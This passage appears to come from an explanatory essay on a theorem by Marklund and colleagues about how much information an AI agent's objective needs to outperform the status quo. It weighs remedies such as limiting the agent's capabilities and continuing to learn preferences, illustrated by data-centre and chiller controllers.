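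With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p = one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the objective needs millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem shows how the difficulty grows, but their conclusion depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

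It also assumes that a designer who knows the value of one outcome can infer nothing about the value of any other. This is false in a building, because if 16 °C is too cold then so is 15 °C, and two numbers describe a comfort band. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the bound would stay very large, because reaching a given group may be about as hard as reaching a given outcome. The main disagreement seems to be over how far a few such regularities can summarize people's preferences.

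Their first remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities. They prove that, under a mild condition, a suitably limited agent can do better than the status quo even if its objective contains very little information. One way to limit the agent is to penalize departures from a familiar way of acting. Google similarly kept its data-centre controller within a narrow operating range, and Zhan and colleagues trained their policy to stay near past actions. The theorem also does not rule out action constraints, because it concerns objectives that depend only on outcomes. This supports using building methods on agents, but with the same drawback Google faced, which is that an agent confined to familiar actions will not find the unfamiliar ones that would have helped most.

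The other remedy is to keep learning what people want while the agent is running. The chiller teams did this when they corrected their limits after the controller went live. They had time because an over-strict limit on a chiller wastes only a little energy until someone fixes it. The power company in the thought experiment might not discover its mistake until the blackout.
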